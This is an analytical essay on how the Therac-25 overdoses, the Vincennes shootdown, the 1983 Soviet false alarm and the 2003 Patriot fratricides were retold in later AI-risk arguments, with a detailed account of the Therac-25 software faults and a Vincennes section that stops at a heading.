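# How early automation accidents were retold in later arguments about AI risk

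## The accidents, the people who retold them and how to check a retelling

Four episodes in the history of computer control recur in writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). In 1983 the computers of the Soviet Union's satellite warning system falsely reported that American missiles had been launched. From 1985 to 1987 a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave six patients massive overdoses. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft. Engineers, ethicists, campaigners and AI researchers have told these stories ever since, often to make a point about machines that did not exist at the time. A *retelling* is a later account of such an event, used in an argument about another technology. Readers can check a retelling against the *record*, which consists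 of inquiry reports, testimony, technical data and first-hand accounts.

The main source on the Therac-25 is a magazine article, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, in which Leveson and Turner (1993) pieced the events together from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is a formal inquiry into the Vincennes case by Rear Admiral Fogarty, with an endorsement by Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* gives the number of dead as 290. Two official summaries cover Patriot. One is by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The other, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado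 GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), covers only the British aircraft. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) gathered accounts of the 1983 alarm from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews.

| Event | Date | Place | System | Outcome | Main source of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet false alarm | 26 September 1983 | Serpukhov-15 command centre, Kaluga region | Oko early-warning satellites and their computers | No deaths; many writers count it as a near miss | Podvig, drawing on interviews with the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov |
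| Therac-25 overdoses | June 1985 to January 1987 | Clinics in Marietta, Tyler and Yakima (US) and Hamilton (Canada) | Therac-25 radiotherapy accelerator | Six overdoses, at least two of them fatal | Leveson and Turner |
| Iran Air 655 | 3 July 1988 | Persian Gulf | Aegis combat system on USS Vincennes | 290 deaths | US Department of Defense |
| Patriot shootdowns | March and April 2003 | Kuwait and Iraq | Patriot air and missile defence system | Two aircraft lost, three aircrew dead | Defense Science Board; Ministry of Defence |

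Accounts of these events can differ without any of them being wrong. The Tornado was shot down at 23:48 on 22 March in the time zone the British inquiry used, which was 02:48 on 23 March local time, so both dates are right. The Defense Science Board counts three Patriot incidents where others count two, because it includes an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery. The Therac-25 patient in Hamilton died of cancer, not the overdose, so counting every patient who later died gives a higher figure than counting only deaths from radiation.

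The four records also vary widely in quality. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole. The manufacturer's software development and quality control are still only partly known, and Leveson and Turner warned that they could not guarantee the accuracy of their documents, many of which are not public. The American military investigated its own actions in the Vincennes case, and the Secretary of Defense approved the findings only as modified by later endorsers. The full Defense Science Board report is classified. Its public summary covers the Patriot shootdowns in about a page and acknowledges that the data were often too limited to determine exact causes. For the 1983 case, Podvig calls the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents virtually nonexistent. A claim that these records don't support may still be true.

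### Automation, autonomy and AI

*Automation* means that a machine carries out, by fixed rules, a task that people once performed. *Autonomy* is how much a machine does without further human action. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. *AI* is the loosest of the three terms, but in current debates it mostly refers to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data rather than having a programmer write them.

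None of the four systems used machine learning. A single programmer wrote the Therac-25's software in assembly language, which is close to the computer's instructions. Aegis tracked aircraft and displayed data about them, and Crowe noted that nobody had advertised it as able to identify an aircraft's type. Patriot sorted its targets by criteria that engineers had programmed. The Soviet warning computers applied an algorithm from the 1970s and early 1980s to satellite signals.

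The difference matters more for some arguments than for others. The blog post *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) gives a common reason for keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, which is that people usually don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. The old accidents give little support to this worry. The British inquiry could identify the criteria in Patriot's computer and judge them too broad, which is hard to do with a trained network. The accidents are more relevant to the worry that people will defer to a machine, because deference depends on what the operator believes and hardly at all on how the machine works inside.

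A machine with a *human in the loop* cannot act until a person approves, while one with a *human on the loop* acts unless a supervising person stops it. The same Patriot equipment and crew could work under either arrangement, depending on the mode selected. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, describes both modes in his memoir *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the battery fires unless the operator intervenes.

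*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Showing that an operator followed a faulty display is not enough to establish bias, because the display may have been the only information available. Whether experiments support the lessons people draw from the concept is a separate question.

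A *threat model* is an explicit account of what could go wrong, how it could happen and what the consequences would be. Accident stories are attractive material for threat models because they already describe how something went wrong.

### Who retold the accidents

Software engineers were the first to retell the accidents. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, opened an online forum on computer risks on 1 August 1985, according to Senki's *In Tribute to Peter G. Neumann (1932–2026)*, and ran it for more than forty years. Its full name, printed in The Risks Digest's *Index to Volume 1* (1986), was the Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems, but most people call it RISKS. It began as a political compromise. Some leaders of the Association for Computing Machinery, the computer scientists' professional society, wanted the society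 to condemn President Reagan's planned missile shield as too risky, and the society's president asked Neumann to set up a public forum instead. The first Therac-25 overdose had happened two months before the forum opened, but hardly anyone outside the clinic knew of it.

The engineers wanted to show that software could kill and that companies were building dangerous machines without the necessary discipline. Leveson and Turner wrote that the lessons they drew applied wherever computers control dangerous devices, which makes their article a retelling as well as the main record. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still fit hardware backups, software often controls those too.

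Computer ethicists use the case in the classroom to teach professional duty. The abstract of Leveson and Turner's paper at the Online Ethics Center, a library of teaching material, gives two main causes for the overdoses, errors in the software and the manufacturer's neglect of proper software engineering. Future engineers can resolve to avoid both failings, which makes the case suitable for such a course.

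From about 2008, the debate over autonomous weapons brought the two military cases to a new audience. Opponents of such weapons cite the shootdowns to argue that a nominal supervisor cannot restrain a fast machine. Defenders can cite the Vincennes to argue nearly the opposite, since the inquiry found that the sensor data were accurate and the crew misread them. Other writers take neither side and study how to operate the weapons, but they draw different lessons from Patriot. Hawley stresses naive trust in the system and poor preparation of its crews. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis, and conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create automation bias. The article *Machine Failing* traces the problem back to procurement, arguing that operators could try the software only at the end of development, when it was too late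 or too expensive to change the design. These writers hardly dispute one another's facts but disagree about which cause someone should have removed, so checking the facts will not settle their disagreement.

Writers on catastrophic AI risk prefer the 1983 alarm. They use it to illustrate how a machine's mistake could threaten everybody at once, and how one person's doubt might be the last safeguard. *Machine Failing* describes leading scholars and policymakers who also liken the hazards of autonomous military systems to the nuclear close calls of the Cold War. One of them, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, reimagined the Cuban Missile Crisis with autonomous ships. Earlier, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, told engineers about the alarm as a story about missile warning. Podvig, whose 2025 paper is now the fullest sceptical treatment of the alarm,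 was thus one of its early retellers.

### Checking a retelling

A retelling often combines several claims in one sentence, so checking it begins with separating them. Suppose somebody writes that in 2003 a Patriot battery in autonomous mode shot down a British jet, and that machines should therefore never choose targets by themselves. The shootdown certainly happened, and FlightGlobal (2004) did use the words "autonomous mode". But the Ministry of Defence had written that the battery was "operating autonomously", meaning that it had no direct link to headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring unit. The claim that the machine chose and fired alone is false as it stands. The computer classified the jet, a Tornado, as a missile, and the crew then had about a minute to decide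 and launched.

The last step is to check whether the conclusion still follows from the corrected facts. In this example, the argument against machines that fire by themselves loses its evidence. The corrected facts do support a related argument, that a person who must approve a machine's judgement within a minute, with little other information, adds less protection than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. A changed word doesn't always distort the original meaning. SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon's panel, the Defense Science Board, thought Patriot had "too much autonomy". The Board had called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and asked for more operator control, so SpaceNews preserved its complaint in different words.

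Some alterations recur in retellings, and the most common is *cutting causes*. Leveson and Turner complained that most earlier accounts of the Therac-25 blamed a software error "and stopped there". Any short version of a long inquiry has to leave things out, but an omission becomes serious only when the missing cause would have changed the lesson.

*Moving the error* means shifting the fault from the human to the machine or back again. The Vincennes case is easy to retell this way because Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and, a few paragraphs later, recommended improving its displays. Someone who quotes only one of those passages can cite the Pentagon in support of blaming either the human or the machine.

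*Merging cases* means treating two events as one. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. Investigators traced the failure to a timing fault in the software. The 2003 batteries failed in the opposite way, by hitting aircraft they should not have fired at. The Register (2004) reprinted passages from the official report on Dhahran in the week after the British findings on the Tornado came out. Comparing the two is legitimate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that a single "Patriot bug" explains both.

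*Adding a counterfactual* means stating what would have happened otherwise. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, asks how one man "may have saved the world". No inquiry can document a war that didn't happen, so a reader can only check the steps that would have led to it, such as who else would have had to believe the alarm and what orders they could have given. Podvig judges the danger "somewhat exaggerated" on that basis.

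*Renaming* means describing old automation in the vocabulary of AI. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, includes a report on the Dhahran fault. Kahn and colleagues do this more mildly when they define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system but, in the same sentence, describe it as occurring between a human and an AI system. Elsewhere they are careful to present the British Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people, as a case that involved no AI.

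Showing that a story was altered doesn't show that it influenced anyone. Evidence of influence comes in three grades. The weakest is that a later author or rule-maker cited the accident, perhaps only as an illustration. The evidence is stronger if they cited it as the reason for a claim or a rule. Kahn and colleagues, for example, base a recommendation about reviewing organisational policy on the comparison of Patriot with Aegis. The strongest evidence is testimony from the people who drafted a rule or a design that the accident made them change it. Hawley's account comes close, describing how the Army, after 2003, added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system, but those changes concerned the same weapon. Showing influence on rules for AI would require similar testimony from the people who wrote those rules.

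Dates alone are poor evidence of an accident's influence. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up a group on computers in radiation therapy in 1979, six years before the first Therac-25 overdose. According to Leveson and Turner, the accidents intensified work already under way. Hawley described the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper but could not interest anyone in the Army. After the shootdowns eleven years later, a member of the investigating team told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything.

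## Therac-25: many causes reduced to one software bug

The Therac-25 was a linear accelerator that treated cancer with a beam of fast electrons. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors, installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. The machine had two modes. In electron mode, the beam itself treated tumours near the surface of the body. In X-ray mode, the electrons struck a target, producing X-rays that could reach deeper tissue.

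X-ray mode needed a beam current about a hundred times as high as electron mode, because the X-rays had to pass through a flattening filter that evened out the dose but absorbed most of the radiation. Electron mode used no filter, and scanning magnets spread the weaker beam over the treatment area.

A turntable rotated the right equipment into the path of the beam. One position held the target and filter for X-rays, and another held the scanning magnets for electrons. In the third, the field-light position, a mirror let the operator see where the beam would fall, and no beam should ever have fired there. If the machine produced the strong X-ray current while the turntable was in either of the other two positions, the patient received a concentrated beam with no target or filter to weaken it. A normal treatment delivered about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use. Leveson and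 Turner collected estimates of 13,000 to 25,000 rads for the worst overdoses. The beam was too dense for the instruments that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading.

Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against such a mismatch with interlocks, devices that block a dangerous action unless a safe condition holds. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of these with software checks.

### The two software faults

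The first fault caused both accidents in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The operator, a fast typist, entered "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key to keep the other entries, and started the beam.

The program consisted of several tasks that ran at the same time and communicated through shared variables. As soon as the operator had entered the mode, which for X-rays also fixed the energy, one task looked up the beam settings and began to set the bending magnets. This took about eight seconds, while the operator was still going through the other entries. The task should have checked for edits throughout that time, but it did so only while a particular flag was on, and a timing routine switched the flag off after the first of several magnets. The task missed any edit made during the rest of the eight seconds,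 and the operator in Tyler reached the bottom of the screen, went back to correct the mode and returned within that time. The task that controlled the turntable did register the correction, so the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and apparently no part of the program compared the beam with the turntable.

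Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on the order or timing of events that the program does not control. Even the Tyler "bug" was two errors, and Leveson and Turner describe a repair for each. For the first, AECL made the program keep the flag on until it had set all the magnets. The second, related error was that the program recorded that the cursor had reached the bottom line but not whether it was still there, so it could treat an entry as finished while the operator was still editing.

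The second fault came to light in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. An operator put the turntable in the field-light position to align a patient, then gave the "set" command, which should have returned it to the treatment position. While the machine got ready, the program repeatedly ran a routine called Set-Up Test, which added 1 to a variable named Class3 on each pass. Another task checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero.

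Class3 was stored in one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator happened to give the "set" command during one of those passes, and the beam came on at full strength with the mirror in its path. The patient received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads in two attempts, instead of the 86 prescribed.

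The program started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once each time, Class3 returned to zero every 25.6 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. A command given at a random moment then had roughly one chance in 256, or 0.4 per cent, of arriving while Class3 was zero. The chance of this happening at least once in n commands is 1 − (255/256)ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 177 commands. Operators used the command routinely, so at that rate the clinics should have seen many more overdoses than they did. Some other condition must also have been necessary, but the published description does not identify it. AECL removed the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

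AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Ordinary use is a poor way to find an error that depends on a keystroke within a particular tenth of a second.

### What the faults leave unexplained

The two faults account for only half of the accidents.

| Date | Clinic | Software fault | What happened to the patient |
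|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta | Unknown | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton | Unknown, possibly the counter | Died of cancer in November 1985 |
| December 1985 | Yakima | Unknown | Survived with minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler | Editing fault | Died of the overdose five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler | Editing fault | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
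| 17 January 1987 | Yakima | Counter | Already terminally ill; died of complications of the overdose in April 1987 |

The faults also do not explain why anyone was hurt. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, examined the Therac-20, an earlier model that AECL had developed with a French company. Its fuses and circuit breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would stop for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were triggering the same fault as in Tyler. On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the scanning of the beam and kept the beam from turning on when the fault occurred. Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on that machine. This is the closest thing in the record to a controlled experiment, with the same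 mistake in the code once with hardware protection and once without it. The protection also allowed the fault to go unnoticed for years.

*Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) describes a tool that calculates which deviations from normal use a design can tolerate. In its models, the Therac-20 tolerated more than the Therac-25, but the two were equally tolerant once the researchers removed the Therac-25's race condition. This seems to favour the single-bug view, but the models cover only how the operator chooses and confirms a mode. A real Therac-25 with that repair would still have had the faulty counter.

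AECL had analyzed the machine's risks in March 1983 but left out programming errors. The analysis used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a feared event back to its possible causes and assigns them probabilities. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode. It justified neither figure, and its stated assumptions suggest that both covered only failures of the computer's hardware.

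A later safety estimate did more direct harm. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. They suspected a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, redesigned that part and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Three months later, a woman in Yakima developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of the manufacturer's figure, the staff had not believed she had received an overdose. They x-rayed her heating pad while looking for another cause of the stripes.

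Reused code also gave AECL false confidence. Parts of the program came from the Therac-6, a simpler machine that produced only X-rays, and some routines came from the Therac-20. The quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the Therac-20 routines until after Borger's discovery. Years of use on the Therac-20 were weak evidence that these routines were safe, because that machine's hardware had kept their errors from causing harm.

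Operators learned from the error messages to carry on. The screen displayed "Malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. Number 54, which appeared in both Tyler accidents, meant that the dose was either too high or too low. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After a fault that the program ranked as minor, the operator could resume treatment with a single key, up to five times. In the first Tyler accident, the operator pressed it while the patient was trying to get off the table. She could not know this because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged.

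Leveson and Turner considered the user interface a side issue. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's article in the same magazine, disagrees. It lists the poor interface and the obscure message among the causes of two deaths, along with software bugs and the machine's failure to shut down permanently. The sequence of events supports a position between the two. The first shot in Tyler was a massive overdose, which a better message could not have prevented. But the easy restart exposed that patient and the last one in Yakima to a second shot, and in Hamilton the operator tried to give the treatment five times.

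AECL also had repeated warnings. In June 1985 Tim Still, the physicist in Marietta, asked the company whether the machine could fire in electron mode without spreading the beam. Three days later its engineers replied that it could not. AECL knew about the injury in Hamilton by the end of July, but when it wrote to American clinics on 1 August, it asked them to check the turntable by eye without mentioning that anyone had been hurt. The Canadian regulator and a consultant for the Hamilton clinic both recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. In February 1986 it told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar cases, and according to the physicist in Tyler, it told him much the same in March.

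After the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to clinics telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. AECL then drew up a longer list of changes, including a circuit that would cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, but it had not installed them when the counter failed in Yakima nine months later. AECL had designed these changes in response to a different bug, before anyone had found the one that caused the Yakima overdose, but a manager at the company acknowledged that they would have prevented it.

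Leveson and Turner concluded that several failings had combined: managers did not follow up reports, AECL trusted the software enough to drop hardware interlocks, the software engineering was poor, and the estimates of risk were unrealistic. They thought it was a mistake to assume that fixing a particular error would prevent future accidents, because "there is always another software bug."

### The single-bug version and the number of deaths

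Popular accounts often mention the race condition and omit most of the other causes. 3DTested's *Notorious software bug was killing people 40 years ago* attributes all six overdoses and three deaths to one bug, and describes the machine as being on a "human killing spree". *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026), a research paper on software robustness, reports that its model captures "the exact race condition that caused real-world Therac-25 accidents". The race condition did cause the two accidents in Tyler, but a reader who knows nothing else about the case will assume that it caused all six.

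Some retellings shorten the story without reducing it to a single bug. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) uses the overdoses to argue for independent checks on software that interprets DNA evidence. It mentions at least four coding errors that could have caused an overdose, then explains one of them in simplified code for lay readers. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) is popular in tone and calls Fritz Hager, the physicist who reproduced the fault in Tyler, the hero of the story, but it also includes AECL's mistaken theory about the switches. *Therac++*, a set of university lecture slides, includes the line "Complex systems fail for complex reasons".

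The race condition probably remains in short accounts of the accidents because it is the easiest part to teach. It has a definite mechanism, a surprising trigger and a clear fix, while a company's failure to investigate complaints takes pages to describe. Leveson and Turner may have contributed to this emphasis. They considered the particular coding error less important than the unsafe design, but they explained the error in more detail than any other cause.

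Leaving out the other causes changes the lesson, because if one coding error killed the patients, the remedy is better code. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) mentions the missing hardware protection, but it cites the case to argue for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof might well have exposed both faults, but only if someone had first written down that the beam and the turntable must always agree. In *The Therac-25*, a 2017 review, Leveson maintained that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, where the program does what its designers asked for but they asked for the wrong thing. Leveson and Turner had already described the Therac-25, the best-known software accident, as unusual because it involved coding errors.

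The 2017 review also simplifies the software's history slightly by describing the Therac-25 as an improved Therac-20 from the same company, with much of the same software. The 1993 article traced the program mainly to the Therac-6, with some routines from the Therac-20. The lesson about reused code still holds, but even the case's main investigator simplified the history when using it to make a point.

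The best-supported number of deaths is three, and sources disagree mostly because they count differently. *Therac-25 Accidents* gives two, which matches the two deaths in Tyler. Adding the patient overdosed in Yakima in 1987 makes three. He already had terminal cancer, and his family's lawsuit alleged that the overdose had shortened his life. A teaching page, *How to Kill People with Bad Software*, names the overdose as the main cause of his death, and Leveson and Turner also attribute it to complications of the overdose. Including the Hamilton patient, who died of cancer, makes four. *Software is infrastructure* reports "at least six confirmed deaths", apparently mistaking the number of overdoses for the number of deaths. That figure cannot be right, because the woman injured in Yakima in 1985 was still alive when Leveson and Turner published their article.

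### From accountability to system safety

Philosophers and ethicists asked who should be held responsible for such injuries. A teaching case on the Therac-25 by Apgar and Prentice (2022) cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1994 article "Computing and Accountability". Nissenbaum developed its argument in a 1996 paper, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, which named four barriers to holding people responsible for harm done through computers. One is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems to be at fault. Another is "bugs", where Nissenbaum criticised developers for excusing errors as unavoidable. The other two are blaming the computer as though it were a moral agent, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

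The Therac-25 fits Nissenbaum's first three barriers well. One programmer wrote the code, other people at AECL decided which interlocks to leave out, and the FDA let the machine onto the market through a procedure for products equivalent to existing ones. Calling the accidents a "killing spree" blames the computer in the way Nissenbaum described. The fourth barrier fits only in part, because patients and families sued and AECL settled. But the company treated the program as its property, refused to show users the source code, and gave the lawyers in one case no information about the programmer.

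Nissenbaum's complaint about "bugs" and the warning that there is always another one can both be right, though they seem to conflict. If errors are inevitable, a manufacturer can't promise perfect software, but it also can't claim to be surprised by an error, and it has a stronger duty to install other protection. The single-bug version leaves this out because it treats the coding error as the whole fault.

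*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, applies the four barriers to machine learning. They argue that systems which learn from data make responsibility and fault still harder to determine. They add to the moral question of blame a test from political science, based on who must explain themselves, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They call the people who can demand the explanation a forum. A good example from the Therac-25 record is the March 1987 meeting at which the clinics, the manufacturer and the American and Canadian regulators reviewed all six accidents. A Canadian official recalled that they reached a consensus in one day. A year earlier the clinics had not known of one another's injured patients, and AECL had answered each clinic's questions separately.

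Engineers took a different lesson about design from Leveson. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. The book belongs to the field of system safety, which treats safety as a property of equipment, people and institutions together. One lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The Therac-25 illustrates why it is not sufficient, since the machine in Tyler treated more than 500 patients before the first accident there. Another lesson is that operator error is a product of the operator's surroundings, which fits the Therac-25 because its operators had learned to ignore its messages.

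*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues on system-safety grounds against the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI by a large group of experts. Dobbe mainly objects to AI safety research that concentrates on the model and its training objective. In a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. American investigators found that the system could not identify the lorry and that its design had let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. Better image recognition would have dealt with only the first problem.

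Such arguments still draw on the Therac-25. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), about lessons from past disasters that responsible AI has failed to learn, cites the 1993 article and Leveson's later work. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into classes.) That later work includes her study of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not accept predicted probabilities as evidence because nobody can verify them. In the 2017 review, Leveson reported that the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme in 54 years, after losing one every three years on average. Other things about submarines also changed over those decades, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule, but it does show that an organisation can run a dangerous technology without the kind of number that misled the staff in Yakima.

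### How far the comparison with AI holds

Informa Tech's *The Deadly Case of the Therac-25* presents the accidents as a possible warning for medical AI. Its argument depends on a difference between conventional software and neural networks, which make predictions by combining many thousands of numerical weights in ways that even their designers can't follow. AECL could find the faulty instruction and change it. "Find the bug and fix it" is much weaker advice for a learned system, because a developer whose network misreads a certain kind of scan usually has no single instruction to correct. Retraining on more examples may help, but it can be hard to tell whether the error has gone or has only become rarer, and the retraining may introduce other errors.

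The Therac-25's code was hard to understand too, so the difference is easy to exaggerate. A consultant who inspected it for AECL found no wrong paths in the routines for scanning and energy selection, but could not vouch for their reliability because the code was so complex and time was short. AECL responded by adding interlocks that did not depend on the computer. After the last accident, an FDA official also could not express reasonable confidence in the safety of the entire system, even if AECL's repair worked. Later that year Ed Miller, who directed the FDA's standards enforcement for such devices, wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem. Miller was confident, though, that the new safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

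That confidence did not require anyone to understand the remaining faults. A circuit that stops the beam after one excessive pulse works the same way whether the cause is an overflowing counter, a race condition or a trained model that has selected the wrong treatment. The argument for independent safeguards therefore also applies to AI, if anything more strongly, because learned behaviour is harder to repair than a line of code, which makes removing every fault even less feasible.

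A safeguard like the pulse circuit needs something to measure, and engineers could build it because they knew how much radiation was too much. Dobbe also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud after a risk-scoring system had helped to select cases. No instrument can detect that an official has accused an innocent family. Dobbe recommends a legal right to contest such decisions, which works more slowly and depends on people using it.

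A safeguard also needs a source of information independent of the system it guards. The operator in Tyler was in a position to notice a mistreatment and stop it, but her only information came from a screen fed by the overwhelmed dose monitors. The screen showed that the patient had received 6 of 202 units, so she pressed the key to continue.

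## USS Vincennes: whether the computer or the crew was wrong

The operator in Tyler had no other information when the screen was wrong, but the computers on USS Vincennes correctly recorded an airliner climbing steadily along a civilian air route. The crew shot it down, believing it was a fighter diving towards the ship. Some later writers have blamed the crew, while others have blamed the machine or the crew's faith in it.

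The record is unusually detailed. For the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with magnetic tapes from Aegis, the cruiser's system of radar, computers and displays. The tapes recorded, second by second, the position, speed and height of every aircraft in the system and the buttons most operators pressed. They did not record the buttons pressed by the captain, Will Rogers, or by two senior officers beside him, so nobody can tell what those three called up on their consoles.

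### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already in combat when the airliner took off. Iranian gunboats had been challenging merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz that morning, and at about 06:15 GMT one group fired at the cruiser's helicopter. The Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed in on the boats and opened fire at 06:43. The Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the engagement.

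Rogers also had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to the airfield at Bandar Abbas about a week earlier, and there had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. An Iranian patrol plane to the west was well placed to guide an attacker. A year before, an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, USS Stark.

Iran Air 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 06:47. Airliners and military aircraft shared the airfield. The flight was 27 minutes late, so it matched no departure in the timetables the Vincennes crew had. Its route led almost straight over the ship. An operator labelled the new radar track "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing orders to give that label to every track originating in Iran. General Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed Fogarty's report before Admiral Crowe did and decided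 to have those orders corrected.

About three minutes later, the crew identified the aircraft as an F-14. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, while a Mode II reply suggests a military one. Flight 655 answered in Mode III, with the code 6760, throughout its flight. But the sailor in charge of identification briefly saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuits. Several people believed that the signals intelligence section had also reported F-14s, although its staff denied it. Another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large display.

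Rogers's chief adviser on air defence told the task force commander that an F-14 was closing and that the Vincennes intended to engage it at 20 nautical miles. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. At about the same time, an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", short for commercial aircraft, to Rogers and the adviser. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

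By then the forward gun had jammed. The ship turned under full rudder at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

The pilot did not answer the warnings. Rogers counted this silence as a sign of hostility, but it was very weak evidence of it. The first warning on the military distress frequency addressed an "unidentified Iranian aircraft", and later ones an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". Those on the international frequency addressed an unknown or unidentified aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. Even if he was, he might not have realised the warnings were meant for him. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* cites the Navy's admission that only one transmission was clear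 enough to rule out any other aircraft. The frigate USS Sides, not the Vincennes, sent it about 40 seconds before the launch.

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but held back, partly because his ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who coordinated information on air contacts began to report that it was descending. The heights below come from the tapes.

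| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Height recorded by Aegis (feet) | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | The crew hear of a Mode II reply and an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The task force commander agrees to an engagement; an officer suggests an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
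| 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 | Reports of a descent begin late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 | About 12,400 | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The crew had to complete several manual steps to fire the missiles. One operator pressed the button for a missile-guidance radar more than twenty times, because the officer who had to authorise it had not completed the sequence. That officer kept pressing "engage" while the system was prompting him to select a weapon. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key.

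### The altitude error

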